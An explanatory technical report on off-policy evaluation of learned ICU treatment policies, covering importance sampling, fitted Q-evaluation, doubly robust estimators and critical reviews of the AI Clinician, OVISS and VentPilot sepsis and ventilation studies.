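This result always stays within the range of the recorded rewards, but it has some bias, which shrinks as the number of patients grows. An estimate of 87 corresponds to 93% survival and looks believable, but it depends almost entirely on patient 1. If she had died, the estimate would have been −91.

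The effective sample size reveals the problem:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{7.2^2}{41.2}\approx 1.3$$

The effective sample size would be 4 if the records had equal weights. Because the weights are unequal, the four records give about as much information on the new policy as 1.3 patients treated under it.

Weighted importance sampling is still widely used. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applied it to 6,928 held-out patients from MIMIC-IV and computed a confidence interval from 10,000 resamples. Resampling shows how much the estimate varies with the patients sampled, but it can't make up for the lack of outcome data on treatments that few of them received.

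*EHR-MPC* (2026) uses a per-decision version, which weights each window's reward by the doses up to that window, so a later disagreement doesn't reduce the weight of an earlier reward. This helps when every window has a reward, such as the study's fall in SOFA score, but makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end. The study also caps each window's ratio at 10, which limits the influence of any one decision but introduces some bias.

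All these versions need the probability that clinicians would choose each dose, which hospitals don't record. Researchers estimate it with a model that predicts the clinicians' doses. If the model gives an unusual dose a probability of 1% when the true figure is 2%, the patient who received it counts twice as much as they should. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) showed that poorly calibrated probabilities can make the results highly inaccurate even in a simple test problem.

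### Four patients out of 3,855

Many learned policies recommend exactly one dose in each state and so give every other dose a probability of zero. A single disagreement with the clinicians therefore gives the patient a weight of zero. If such a policy agrees with the clinicians half the time, the chance that it agrees on ten decisions in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024, so about four of 3,855 patients would have a nonzero weight.

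Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 sepsis patients in their test data, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. That is more than four because these patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 windows compared with 13 for the whole group. The researchers called 25 the effective sample size, but it is only a count of patients with non-zero weights. The formula above would give a lower figure unless all 25 had equal weights.

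They also tried the policy that always gives the clinicians' most common dose, which matches the clinicians' decisions as closely as a one-dose policy can. Even then, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight, and their stays averaged six windows. Any such estimate is therefore based on patients who died or left intensive care quickly, and is a poor guide to the long, complicated stays in which a better policy might matter most.

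Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual remedy, which is to soften the policy so that it gives the recommended dose, for example, 99% of the time and shares the remaining 1% among the other doses. This makes every weight non-zero but adds little information. With 25 actions, each of the other doses has a probability of about 0.04%. If the clinicians were equally likely to give either dose, one disagreement makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would have. Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that give several reasonable doses a substantial probability and leave the final choice to the doctor.

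They tested four versions of importance sampling on 50 random splits of their data, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluating it on the rest. The two unweighted versions, which do not divide by the sum of the weights, gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100, while the weighted versions gave believable values. Gottesman and colleagues warn that such extreme unweighted results are also a reason to distrust the weighted ones, which rely on the same few patients.

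In one comparison, the best policy appeared to be never giving any fluid or vasopressor. Only patients who had received neither matched this policy, and they were less ill to begin with. Importance sampling should correct for this by giving a very large weight to any severely ill patient who went untreated, but it can't if the data contain no such patients.

Their policies were also unstable. Agreement between policies learned from the same patients after repeated clustering fell from the 26% mentioned earlier to 14% when they used 200 clusters instead of 100. Evaluating one of these policies therefore gives little information about the policy another researcher would get from the same records.

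Some studies avoid the weights and plot the death rate against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The curve is usually U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the gap is zero. This shape does not show that following the policy saves lives, because Gottesman and colleagues got similar U-shapes for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. For vasopressors they could not tell the three curves apart. The curves mainly show that patients who needed little treatment tended to survive. Confounding by indication explains the curve for no treatment. The other two look similar because three of the four non-zero dose levels are so small compared with the highest one that most recommendations lie close to zero on the plot.

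### Predicting the reward instead

Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't look for patients who happened to receive the right series of doses. It estimates the new policy's Q-values in four steps:

1. Start with an arbitrary function *Q*.
2. For each row of the data, calculate a target: the reward plus γ times the average *Q* in the next state, over the doses the new policy might give there.
3. Fit a new function to these targets, and repeat the second step with it until the values settle.
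4. Average the predictions for the patients' first states, again over the doses the new policy might give.

The method needs only the rows and the new policy's probabilities, not a model of how clinicians chose treatments. It can learn from every row, because a record of how a patient responded to one dose is useful even if the new policy would have treated that patient differently the next day.

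The method is vulnerable to extrapolation error when the new policy gives doses that clinicians rarely gave in similar states. Its estimates tend to vary little from one sample of patients to the next, so a wrong estimate can have a narrow confidence interval.

Another approach is to learn a model of how patients respond to treatment, run the new policy on simulated patients and average their rewards. Wang and colleagues took this approach with their sepsis simulator, training a separate model on each patient's record. Because each record contains only the treatments that patient received, the simulated response to any other treatment depends on the model's assumptions. Gottesman and colleagues found that this kind of estimate varied much less than importance sampling estimates but was far too optimistic.

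### Combining the two

Doubly robust estimation starts with the prediction from fitted Q-evaluation and uses the weighted records to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat V(s_{i,0})+\sum_t \gamma^{t}\sum_i \tilde w_{i,t}\Big[r_{i,t}+\gamma \hat V(s_{i,t+1})-\hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\Big]$$

The first term is the predicted value. The part in large brackets is the prediction error in one window, the difference between the function's estimate and what happened next. Its weight $\tilde w_{i,t}$ is the product of the patient's ratios up to window *t*, divided by the sum of those products over all patients.

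The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is accurate if either the predictions or the weights are correct. If the predictions are correct, their errors average out to zero, so the weights don't matter. If the weights are correct, the second term removes the errors in the predictions.

In practice both are often wrong. Patient 1 in the example above carries 6.4/7.2 of the total weight, or 89%. If the function had predicted 90 for her last dose, her survival would add 0.89 × 10, or about 9 points, to the estimate. Her death would have subtracted 0.89 × 190, or about 169 points, pushing any estimate that started below +69 out of the possible range.

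Overoptimistic predictions can also inflate the estimated value of a policy. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, a weighted doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy over the clinicians', but the advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling without a model.

### From a value to a death rate

When the only reward is +100 or −100 at the end, Gottesman and colleagues offer a simple check. If a share *m* of patients die and the average record has *T* windows, then

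$$V\approx\gamma^{T}\,\big[\,100(1-m)-100\,m\,\big]$$

This is how the clinicians' policy in their data got a value of about 30. If no patients had died, the value would be about 51 with the same γ of 0.95 and 13 windows. Yet a model-based estimate for the learned policy could reach 70. To actually have that value, a policy would have to save every patient and also shorten the average record to about seven windows.

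The check is just as useful for newer work. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, built a policy in which a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight combinations of doses and a separate network picks one, mainly by its estimated value. They evaluated it on 500 held-out patients from MIMIC-III with two estimators, using rewards of +1 and −1:

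| Policy | Doubly robust | Fitted Q-evaluation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | +0.667 | +0.567 | 500 |
| Language model with selection | +0.881 | +0.685 | 1.9 |
| Neural Q-learning in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.517 | +0.646 | 1.0 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | +0.395 | 1.0 |

Pei and colleagues report a gain of 0.214 over the clinicians (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300) and note that their policy does better under both estimators. They consider this agreement more informative than either result alone because the two methods fail in different ways. However, the methods are not independent, since the doubly robust estimate starts from the same fitted predictions as the other. For the last two policies in the table, the estimates differ even in sign, and the doubly robust value for random doses is below −1, the lowest possible result.

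Under the formula, a policy with no deaths would earn about 0.92, since patients had about 9.6 decisions each and γ was 0.99. The doubly robust estimate of 0.881 therefore implies that about 2% of patients would die under the new policy, compared with the 15.2% who did die. Fitted Q-evaluation implies 13% for the new policy and 19% for the clinicians. The apparent gain is only about six percentage points, and the clinicians' figure is about four points too high. The errors in these two estimates may partly cancel when researchers compare the policies, but this isn't guaranteed.

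The doubly robust figure deserves little trust because its effective sample size was 1.9, with one of the 500 patients carrying two thirds of the total weight. Pei and colleagues report these diagnostics and say that the values do not measure changes in mortality. They also trained an imitation policy on the same clinicians' decisions, using the same kind of network as they used to estimate the clinicians' probabilities. Its effective sample size was only 2.5. Part of the difference between the imitation policy and the estimated probabilities came from a setting that made the policy favour common doses more strongly, but the result still shows how quickly small differences multiply over a stay.

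At a second hospital, in Beijing, they instead reduced the choice to five levels of vasopressor and blended each policy with the clinicians' own until enough patients had useful weights. The estimated gain fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Random doses, blended the same way, had the same estimated value as the clinicians' policy. Estimates are more trustworthy when a policy resembles current care, but they then measure the effect of a smaller change in treatment.

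Some published gains seem too large to be plausible. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan and colleagues use sepsis records from MIMIC-III to estimate that their policy would result in 78% fewer deaths than the clinicians' treatment. If 15% of patients died under the clinicians, about 3% would die under the new policy. The ARISE FLUIDS trial varied the timing of the same treatments in 1,000 patients and found no difference in survival.

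### Choosing among candidate policies

Training usually produces many policies, from networks of different sizes or from different points in the same training run. Researchers need an estimator that ranks these policies correctly, even if its value estimates are inaccurate. For example, an estimator that overestimates every policy's value by 20 points still ranks the best one first.

Tang and Wiens compared how well four estimators rank candidate policies, using a sepsis simulator where they could run each policy and observe its true value. Fitted Q-evaluation consistently gave the best ranking, but it is slow because researchers have to fit a new function for each candidate, whereas weighted importance sampling can use one model of the clinicians' decisions for all of them. Tang and Wiens therefore proposed using a fast estimator to remove the weaker candidates and a slower, more accurate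 one to choose among the rest.

Their result is one reason fitted Q-evaluation is now so common, but the simulator was much simpler than a hospital, and its records had no mistakes in the order of events. In the diabetes simulations of Frost and colleagues, such mistakes led fitted Q-evaluation to predict results up to three times too good. The highest of many estimates is also probably too high, so researchers who choose a policy by its estimate need new patients to find out how good it is.

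*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimators side by side: simulated patients, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate. Readers can see where the methods disagree, but not which of them is right. Agreement between two methods is also weaker evidence when one relies on the other's predictions.

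### When random doses win

In *Position* (2024), Luo and colleagues tested whether these estimators could detect an obviously bad policy. They compared ten policies on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, using nine measures, three rewards and 13 groups of patients, in 17,550 evaluations. Five were deliberately naive, such as giving random doses, giving no one any drugs, or giving everyone the highest dose of both drugs. The researchers expected that none of the five would ever come first.

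This table shows some results for one of the rewards, which subtracts a scaled early-warning score in each window and another point if the patient dies. Values closer to zero are better. The clinicians' actual result was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |
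| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Highest doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |

With every estimator, random doses appear better than the clinicians and three of the four learned policies. In the doubly robust estimates, giving every patient the highest doses ranks second. These estimates also put every policy, even giving no drugs, far above what the clinicians achieved, so their scale must be wrong. Luo and colleagues attribute this to errors in both parts of the estimate, the clinicians' probabilities and the predicted values.

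They found that their model of the clinicians was least accurate where its probabilities were smallest, and those probabilities produce the largest weights. Recalibrating the model, which should bring its probabilities closer to the true frequencies, made the largest weights even larger. Some naive policies still beat the clinicians after recalibration.

In one group of patients, conservative Q-learning did do better than imitation on nearly every measure. But these were patients whose condition improved quickly, which a doctor could not have known when choosing their doses. The study's more lasting contribution is a simple test for estimators. Any evaluation should include random doses, no treatment and a model that imitates clinicians, and the estimator has failed if random doses score better than the clinicians' own.

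### A new reward is a new yardstick

The winner in Luo and colleagues' comparison also depended on the reward. Across their measures for the full test group, ordinary deep Q-learning won most often when the reward was based on the early-warning score, and conservative Q-learning won most often when it was based on survival alone. When the reward was based on SOFA, lactate and survival, imitation won more often than any learned policy.

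A policy's value is its expected total reward, so changing the reward changes what the value measures. In this report's examples, the clinicians' policy has values of about 30, 0.667 and −4.39 in groups of sepsis patients from the same database. These differences don't show that one group received better care. In *Learning from the Unseen* (2026), lower values are better because the study adds up SOFA scores. It estimates 62.1 for always giving intravenous treatment and 68.6 for never giving it, so always giving it is the better policy.

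Researchers can correct for a difference in scale between two rewards. Multiplying a reward of plus or minus 15 for survival by 100/15 makes it plus or minus 100 and doesn't change the ranking of policies. Rescaling isn't enough when only one reward includes organ function, because the two rewards may rank the policies differently.

A policy's value also depends on the discount factor. Gottesman and colleagues used 0.95 and got a value of 30 for their clinicians' policy. With 0.99, the same patient outcomes would have given a value of about 51, which at 0.95 would have meant that nobody died.

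Researchers can't compare policies by the score each earns under its own reward, so they need to judge all the policies on the same outcome. Comparing percentage gains doesn't solve the problem, because adding the same constant to every patient's reward changes the percentages but not which policy is best.

### Reporting an interval

In November 2026, Alif and colleagues proposed a range of values for each policy in ICU-Sepsis. The ends of the range come from the two assumptions compared earlier, that rare treatments always kill the patient and that they work like the average of the common treatments in that state.

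The first assumption gives a true lower limit because death is the worst outcome in the environment. The second gives a true upper limit only if rare treatments are never better than that average.

Without that assumption, the upper end is the value the policy would have if every patient who received a rare treatment survived. It rises from 78.2% to 89.2% for the clinicians' policy and from 78.0% to 99.7% for random doses.

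Alif and colleagues treat a comparison as certified if the lower end of one policy's survival range is above the upper end of the other's. For example, a version of batch-constrained Q-learning that never uses rare treatments has a single survival value, 80.3%. In this environment, it certainly beats implicit Q-learning, which could reach at most 79.5%. But it beats the clinicians, whose range is 78.2% to 89.2%, only if their rare treatments had no hidden benefit.

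They compared policies from 20 learning methods on 50 sets of simulated records. When at least one policy in a pair used rare treatments, the intervals certified only 6.6% of comparisons without assumptions about those treatments. Assuming these treatments had no hidden benefit raised this to 46.3%. Half of the conclusions that needed the assumption would no longer be certified if rare treatments had just 9% of their largest possible benefit.

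Alif and colleagues checked the method in a simpler sepsis simulator, where they knew the true value of every policy. When they gave the method the true effects of common treatments, it certified 152,237 comparisons, and none was wrong. Most of these were mathematically guaranteed to be right, but 41,907 depended on the assumption about hidden benefit, which happened to suit this simulator. When the researchers made rare treatments beneficial in another set of simulations, about two thirds of the conclusions that depended on the assumption were wrong.

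In practice, researchers also have to estimate the effects of common treatments. When Alif and colleagues did this from simulated hospital records, 10.6% of the certified comparisons in the sepsis simulator were wrong. When they instead compared the midpoints of the intervals and kept the same number of comparisons, choosing those with the largest gaps, 8.1% were wrong. Most of the errors involved pairs of policies that never used rare treatments, so the cause was the limited number of records for common treatments. Intervals wide enough to account rigorously for that uncertainty covered 94% of the possible values and certified no comparisons.

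The intervals also don't account for information missing from the state. When Alif and colleagues hid whether the simulated patients had diabetes, 43.7% of the certified comparisons were wrong, compared with 7.5% when the state was complete.

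## Three policies learned from intensive care records

Three systems apply these methods to intensive care. The AI Clinician (2018) recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for sepsis, OVISS (2025) recommends when to add a second vasopressor in septic shock, and VentPilot (2026) recommends ventilator settings. Their developers evaluated them on past records alone. Each team estimated its policy's value and reported that patients did better when their treatment happened to be close to what the algorithm would have recommended.

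### How the AI Clinician works

Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician from the 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions described earlier, keeping a fifth for validation. They clustered the four-hour summaries of patients' conditions into 750 states and added two final states, discharge and death. For each state and each of the 25 dose combinations, they counted which states patients entered next and used the counts to estimate transition probabilities. The reward was +100 for being alive after 90 days and −100 for death, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

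With such a table, an algorithm can calculate the best policy directly. It starts with a random policy, works out the value of every state under it, switches each state to the action with the highest value, and repeats until no switch improves the policy. Komorowski and colleagues left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to keep the result close to ordinary practice. Some of the advice is still unusual. In 237 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action no more than 5% of the time, according to *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics.

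An exclusion rule was meant to remove patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support. It excluded anyone who had received a vasopressor, was off it when data collection ended and died within 24 hours. The rule can be applied without clinical notes or code status, but it can also exclude a patient whose doctors stopped the drug because he was improving and who then died unexpectedly.

The team built 500 models because different clusterings of the same patients give different policies. They estimated the value of each model's policy by weighted importance sampling on the validation patients and kept the model with the highest lower confidence limit. They then tested it on the 79,073 admissions in their second database, a private Philips collection from which the public eICU database was sampled.

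In the second database, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients received a vasopressor 17% of the time, while the policy would have recommended one 30% of the time.

### What a value of 84.5 implies

Gottesman and colleagues' check of converting a value into a death rate can also be used here. In the second database, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. If their records were as long as those in MIMIC-III, about 14.4 windows, the clinicians' policy should be worth about 58, close to the reported 56.9. A policy under which nobody died would be worth about 87, so the AI Clinician's 84.5 implies that only about 1% of patients would die. The patients who count most in the estimate may have had shorter records, and less discounting would raise the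 implied death rate. But even with no discount, that rate is about 8%, half the real one. Komorowski and colleagues note that new treatments for sepsis had uniformly failed to reduce deaths over the previous 10 to 15 years.

Choosing the best of 500 models can't by itself explain the figure, since data from the test hospitals wasn't used to make the choice. But any fault in the estimator affects the results from both databases. The team also kept the chosen policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' policy from 500 different clusterings. The AI Clinician's lower confidence limit was above the clinicians' upper limit in 66.4% of them. In the remaining third, the choice of clustering, which has no medical meaning, was enough to make the advantage uncertain.

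The database lists laboratory results at the time staff took the sample, so the algorithm received some results before doctors could have seen them. This could have biased the estimate, but when the researchers moved the results of slower tests four hours later, the estimate barely changed, at 85.1.

### The policy of giving nothing

Jeter, Josef and colleagues published the best-known critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, in February 2019. They pointed to a chart in the original paper showing that, in most of the 500 models, giving no fluid or vasopressor to anyone had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment. They argued that something had to be wrong with the model or the evaluation if leaving every septic patient untreated looked better than intensive care.

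Komorowski and colleagues replied a month later. They attributed the zero-drug result to the problem described earlier, that only the healthiest patients match such a policy. They argued that the AI Clinician's estimate did not have the same problem, because its policy gives more vasopressor than the clinicians did. If a bias towards untreated patients explained the result, they argued, the system would mostly recommend no treatment.

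Their explanation of the zero-drug result is surely right, but it weakens their evidence. The same method produced the 84.5, which is reliable only if the patients who dominate the estimate resemble the rest. The policy's average dose doesn't show that they do. Recorded fluid doses were close to the recommended ones about 36% of the time. If each window had an independent 36% chance of a match, fewer than one patient in a million would match through 14 windows. But real matches come in runs, and a stable patient who needs little of either drug can match for days. Such patients could dominate the estimate even if the policy would give plenty of vasopressor to others. Reporting how ill the most heavily weighted patients were would show whether this happened.

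Jeter and colleagues offered a different explanation, that the algorithm learns to avoid treating very sick patients to avoid blame for their deaths. This is mistaken about the training, because the algorithm learned from the transition table, which included those deaths, and importance weights depend on the doses a patient received, not on whether she died. The argument applies better to the choice among 500 models. A model gets a better score if it recommends different doses from those given to patients who died, because those deaths then carry almost no weight. Picking the highest score therefore favours models that recommend different doses in fatal cases, whether or not those doses would have saved anyone.

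### The re-creation and the patient with low blood pressure

Jeter and colleagues also tried to rebuild the system. They had asked for the code in October 2018 and received a link to it four days before they posted their critique, so they worked from the published description and changed some of it:

| | AI Clinician | Re-creation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients from MIMIC-III | 17,083 admissions, treated or not | 5,366 who received both drugs |
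| Window | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Deaths | 18.9% | 40% |

Their best policy had an estimated value of about 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the clinicians. But their plot of its advice for one patient shows that it recommended neither drug for much of a 15-hour stretch when his mean blood pressure was below 65 mm Hg.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the example came from a different model and a single hand-picked patient. The patient's clinicians had also treated him unusually, leaving his blood pressure at about 50 for more than 10 hours with hardly any extra vasopressor, presumably for reasons not recorded in the data. They also said that a group in which everyone receives both drugs leaves out one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all.

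These are fair objections. Selecting patients by treatments they received later also means that every patient not yet on a vasopressor will soon need one, which distorts what the algorithm learns about waiting. The re-creation therefore can't show what the AI Clinician would have advised, but it does show that a policy trained in much the same way can get a high estimated value and still recommend something most doctors would consider dangerous.

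There was less disagreement about the four-hour window. Jeter and colleagues objected that it can hide the drop in blood pressure that prompted clinicians to give a vasopressor. The reply conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it an initial compromise with the available data. The later diabetes simulations by Frost and colleagues support the critics on this point.

They disagreed more sharply about the advice itself. Jeter and colleagues considered a vasopressor plainly harmful for a patient with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that most of the recommended doses were low, and cited a new randomized trial in which early norepinephrine brought shock under control more often. Better evidence now comes from the ARISE FLUIDS trial, which tested earlier vasopressors, roughly the change the AI Clinician would make, and found no difference in survival. The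 trial didn't test doses tailored to each patient, but it makes a fall in deaths from 16% to 1% even harder to believe.

### Two other pieces of evidence in the dispute

Jeter and colleagues had asked how well the transition table fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues used the table to simulate 2.5 million courses of treatment under the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records, and the average course lasted 14.51 windows, against 14.42. However, a table made by counting transitions will almost automatically reproduce the average mortality and course length in its source records, even if its states mix very different patients. The simulation doesn't test whether the table can predict the effects of changing doses, which is necessary for evaluating a new policy.

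The other evidence was a plot of deaths against the gap between given and recommended doses. The original paper presents it as further validation because deaths were lowest where the gap was zero, but Gottesman and colleagues could also produce this kind of plot with random doses. Jeter and colleagues noticed that the two databases gave different results for patients who received less fluid than recommended. In MIMIC-III, a shortfall of up to 1.2 litres was associated with nearly double the mortality, while in the Philips data it was associated with no difference. Komorowski and colleagues attributed this partly to noise in the smaller group of 3,417 and partly to real uncertainty about whether withholding fluid does harm.

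They also pointed out a flaw in the plot that their critics had missed. The plot averages each patient's gaps over the stay, so a patient who received a litre too much one day and a litre too little the next counts as a perfect match. When they added up the absolute gaps instead, the result was different. They described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and said, as the original paper had, that it needed prospective testing.

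### OVISS and the second vasopressor

OVISS addresses the narrower question of when to add a second drug for septic shock. Doctors first give norepinephrine, and if that isn't enough they can add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels by a different route. According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, guidelines suggest adding it when the norepinephrine dose passes 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a better rule.

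They used 14,453 patients who were already receiving norepinephrine. The algorithm learned from 3,608 of them, at five hospitals in California, and the researchers tested it on another 628 from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere. At each hour, for up to 120 hours after shock began, the only decision was whether to start vasopressin. In the outside hospitals the rule would have started it in far more patients, and in milder cases:

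| When vasopressin starts | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who receive it | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose, µg/kg/min | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate, mmol/L | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The reward combines death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) use OVISS as the worked example in their guide, *ABC’S of AI*, and give two of the weights: −20 for a death and +1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. They warn that small rewards repeated every hour can outweigh the penalty for death. Before discounting, 20 hours with a falling dose would cancel that penalty.

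The norepinephrine reward has a more specific problem: vasopressin is itself a vasopressor, and trials have confirmed that patients who receive it need less norepinephrine. The algorithm is therefore rewarded for replacing one drug with another, whether or not the patient improves. The SOFA score may add to this, since its standard version counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin. The rule could favor vasopressin partly because of how the researchers defined the reward.

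### The odds ratio of 0.81

For every patient and every hour, Kalimouttou and colleagues recorded whether the clinicians' action matched the rule's, then compared the odds of dying in hospital. This comparison is the main clinical result, and it doesn't use the reward. They weighted each hour by the inverse of the estimated probability of the treatment given, which is a standard way to adjust for a condition that changes during treatment. For example, if doctors gave vasopressin to one in five patients in a certain condition, each one who received it counted five times. The odds of death were lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

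Doctors seldom started vasopressin exactly when the rule recommended it. Of the 2,362 patients who received the drug and for whom the rule recommended it at some point, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour. At least 5,698 of the 8,884 patients whom the rule would have treated never received it. Most of the agreement between the doctors and the rule must therefore come from hours before vasopressin had been either given or recommended, or after it had been both.

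Kalimouttou and colleagues ran more checks for confounding than most studies in this field:

| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Pittsburgh hospitals, adjusted for hospital and unit | 0.87 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.11 |
| False outcome: death in an odd or even hour | 1.17 | 0.94 to 1.44 |
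| False treatment: vasopressin for all at two hours | 1.10 | 0.94 to 1.30 |

The second row matters because a hospital that starts vasopressin early may also be quicker with antibiotics. It covers only the Pittsburgh group, so the change from 0.81 isn't all due to the adjustment, but the interval is now consistent with no effect. The result also lost statistical significance with two-hour windows and with equal weights on the parts of the reward. With a discount factor of 0.95 per hour, a reward a day away keeps 29% of its weight, compared with 79% at 0.99, so some change in the policy is natural. But if starting vasopressin by this rule saves lives, the finding should not depend on so many settings.

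The last two rows are falsification tests, which look for an association where there should be none. Both found none, but neither is a strong test. Very sick patients are no more likely to die in an odd-numbered hour than in an even one, so the odd-hour test would find no association even if severity heavily confounded the main result. Giving everyone vasopressin at two hours is a real treatment plan that could affect outcomes. If early vasopressin helps most patients, this plan should have shown some benefit.

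Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46 for their odds ratio of 0.81. Because deaths were common, the odds ratio exaggerates the difference in risk, and the usual correction is to take its square root. The inverse of √0.81 is a risk ratio of 1.11, and the formula given earlier then yields 1.46. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were 1.46 times as common when care matched the rule and lowered the risk of death by the same factor. A weaker factor, with a value of about 1.27, could move the upper limit of the interval from 0.91 to no effect. The data did not include the source of infection or how quickly doctors controlled it, and Murray and colleagues add antibiotics and other vasopressors to the list. Any of these could plausibly have an effect of that size.

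Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared the learned rule with three simple ones, such as starting vasopressin when lactate passes 4 mmol/L, and all three did worse than the clinicians. Murray and colleagues object that these simple rules are not clinically relevant, because current guidance favours starting earlier. They suggest comparing the learned rule with ones that start vasopressin at a lactate above 2 mmol/L, at a norepinephrine dose above 0.25, or after six hours of shock. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the learned rule is better than simply starting vasopressin earlier.

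### What trials of vasopressin found

Unlike most policies in this field, OVISS recommends a drug that researchers have tested in large randomized trials. One of these, VASST, compared vasopressin with norepinephrine in 778 patients with septic shock. According to *Vasopressin and its analogues in shock states*, survival was the same in both groups at 28 and 90 days. The drug made no difference to the sickest patients, whom the investigators had expected to benefit. *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* reports that among patients with milder shock, who needed less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, 26.5% died within 28 days with vasopressin and 35.7% without it (p = 0.05).

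For an 80-kilogram patient, 15 micrograms per minute is 0.19 micrograms per kilogram per minute, almost exactly the median dose at which the OVISS rule starts vasopressin. The rule is therefore consistent with the trial's subgroup result, but the subgroup evidence is weak. The test of whether the drug worked better in milder cases gave p = 0.10, and the finding was the opposite of what the investigators had predicted.

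VANISH, published in 2016, gave vasopressin earlier and at a higher dose. It found no difference in deaths or kidney injury but less use of dialysis, according to *Vasopressin versus norepinephrine in septic shock*. In OVISS, care that matched the rule was also associated with less dialysis, with an odds ratio of 0.47 (0.46 to 0.49). Fewer than half as many patients received dialysis as died, yet this interval is much narrower than the one for deaths, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

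Murray and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of trials of vasopressin and similar drugs that found a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). About 41% of the OVISS patients in outside hospitals died. An odds ratio of 0.81 would lower that to about 36%, a risk ratio of 0.88. This is just inside the optimistic end of the trials' interval, so OVISS doesn't contradict them. Timing might explain a larger benefit, since treatment in the trials was not timed for each patient. The 19% reduction in odds is enough to justify a trial of the rule, but it shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the rule's effect.

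### VentPilot

VentPilot learned ventilator settings from patients' records and from intensive care doctors' preferences. A team from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and NYU published the study in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on October 1, 2026. It covered 4,296 adults, with 3,002 used for development, 283 for validation in Seoul and 1,011 for validation at Mayo Clinic. In a weighted comparison, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). Bihorac's own group works on such methods.

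The five-day difference is more than twice the gain in the ARMA trial, where smaller breaths lowered mortality and gave patients about two extra ventilator-free days on average. VentPilot may combine several improvements, and comparing close matches with poor ones exaggerates what adopting the system would change. But a difference this large suggests that the two groups of patients were not alike to begin with.

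Bihorac notes that the larger figure comes from the smaller group, and that clinicians may agree with an algorithm more often when a patient's course is easier to manage. A separate fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over the clinicians. That result is in units of the study's reward, so it can't confirm the figure of 5.0 days, and any error caused by information missing from the records would affect both results.

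### How agreement can mark the easier patients

All three teams compared patients whose care matched the algorithm's recommendations with patients whose care did not. An invented example shows how this comparison can mislead. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients are easy to treat and 400 are difficult. For easy patients, doctors mostly give the standard treatment and the algorithm mostly recommends it, so the two match 90% of the time. For difficult patients, they match 30% of the time. The risk of death is 5% for easy patients and 40% for difficult ones, whether or not their doctors follow the algorithm.

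| Group | Care agreed | Of whom died | Care differed | Of whom died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 540 | 27 (5%) | 60 | 3 (5%) |
| Difficult | 120 | 48 (40%) | 280 | 112 (40%) |
| All | 660 | 75 (11%) | 340 | 115 (34%) |

Deaths are three times as common when care differed from the policy's advice, although the advice is worthless. Even a harmful policy could appear to save lives. If following it raised the death rate of difficult patients from 40% to 45%, the overall death rates would be 12% when care matched the advice and 34% when it differed.

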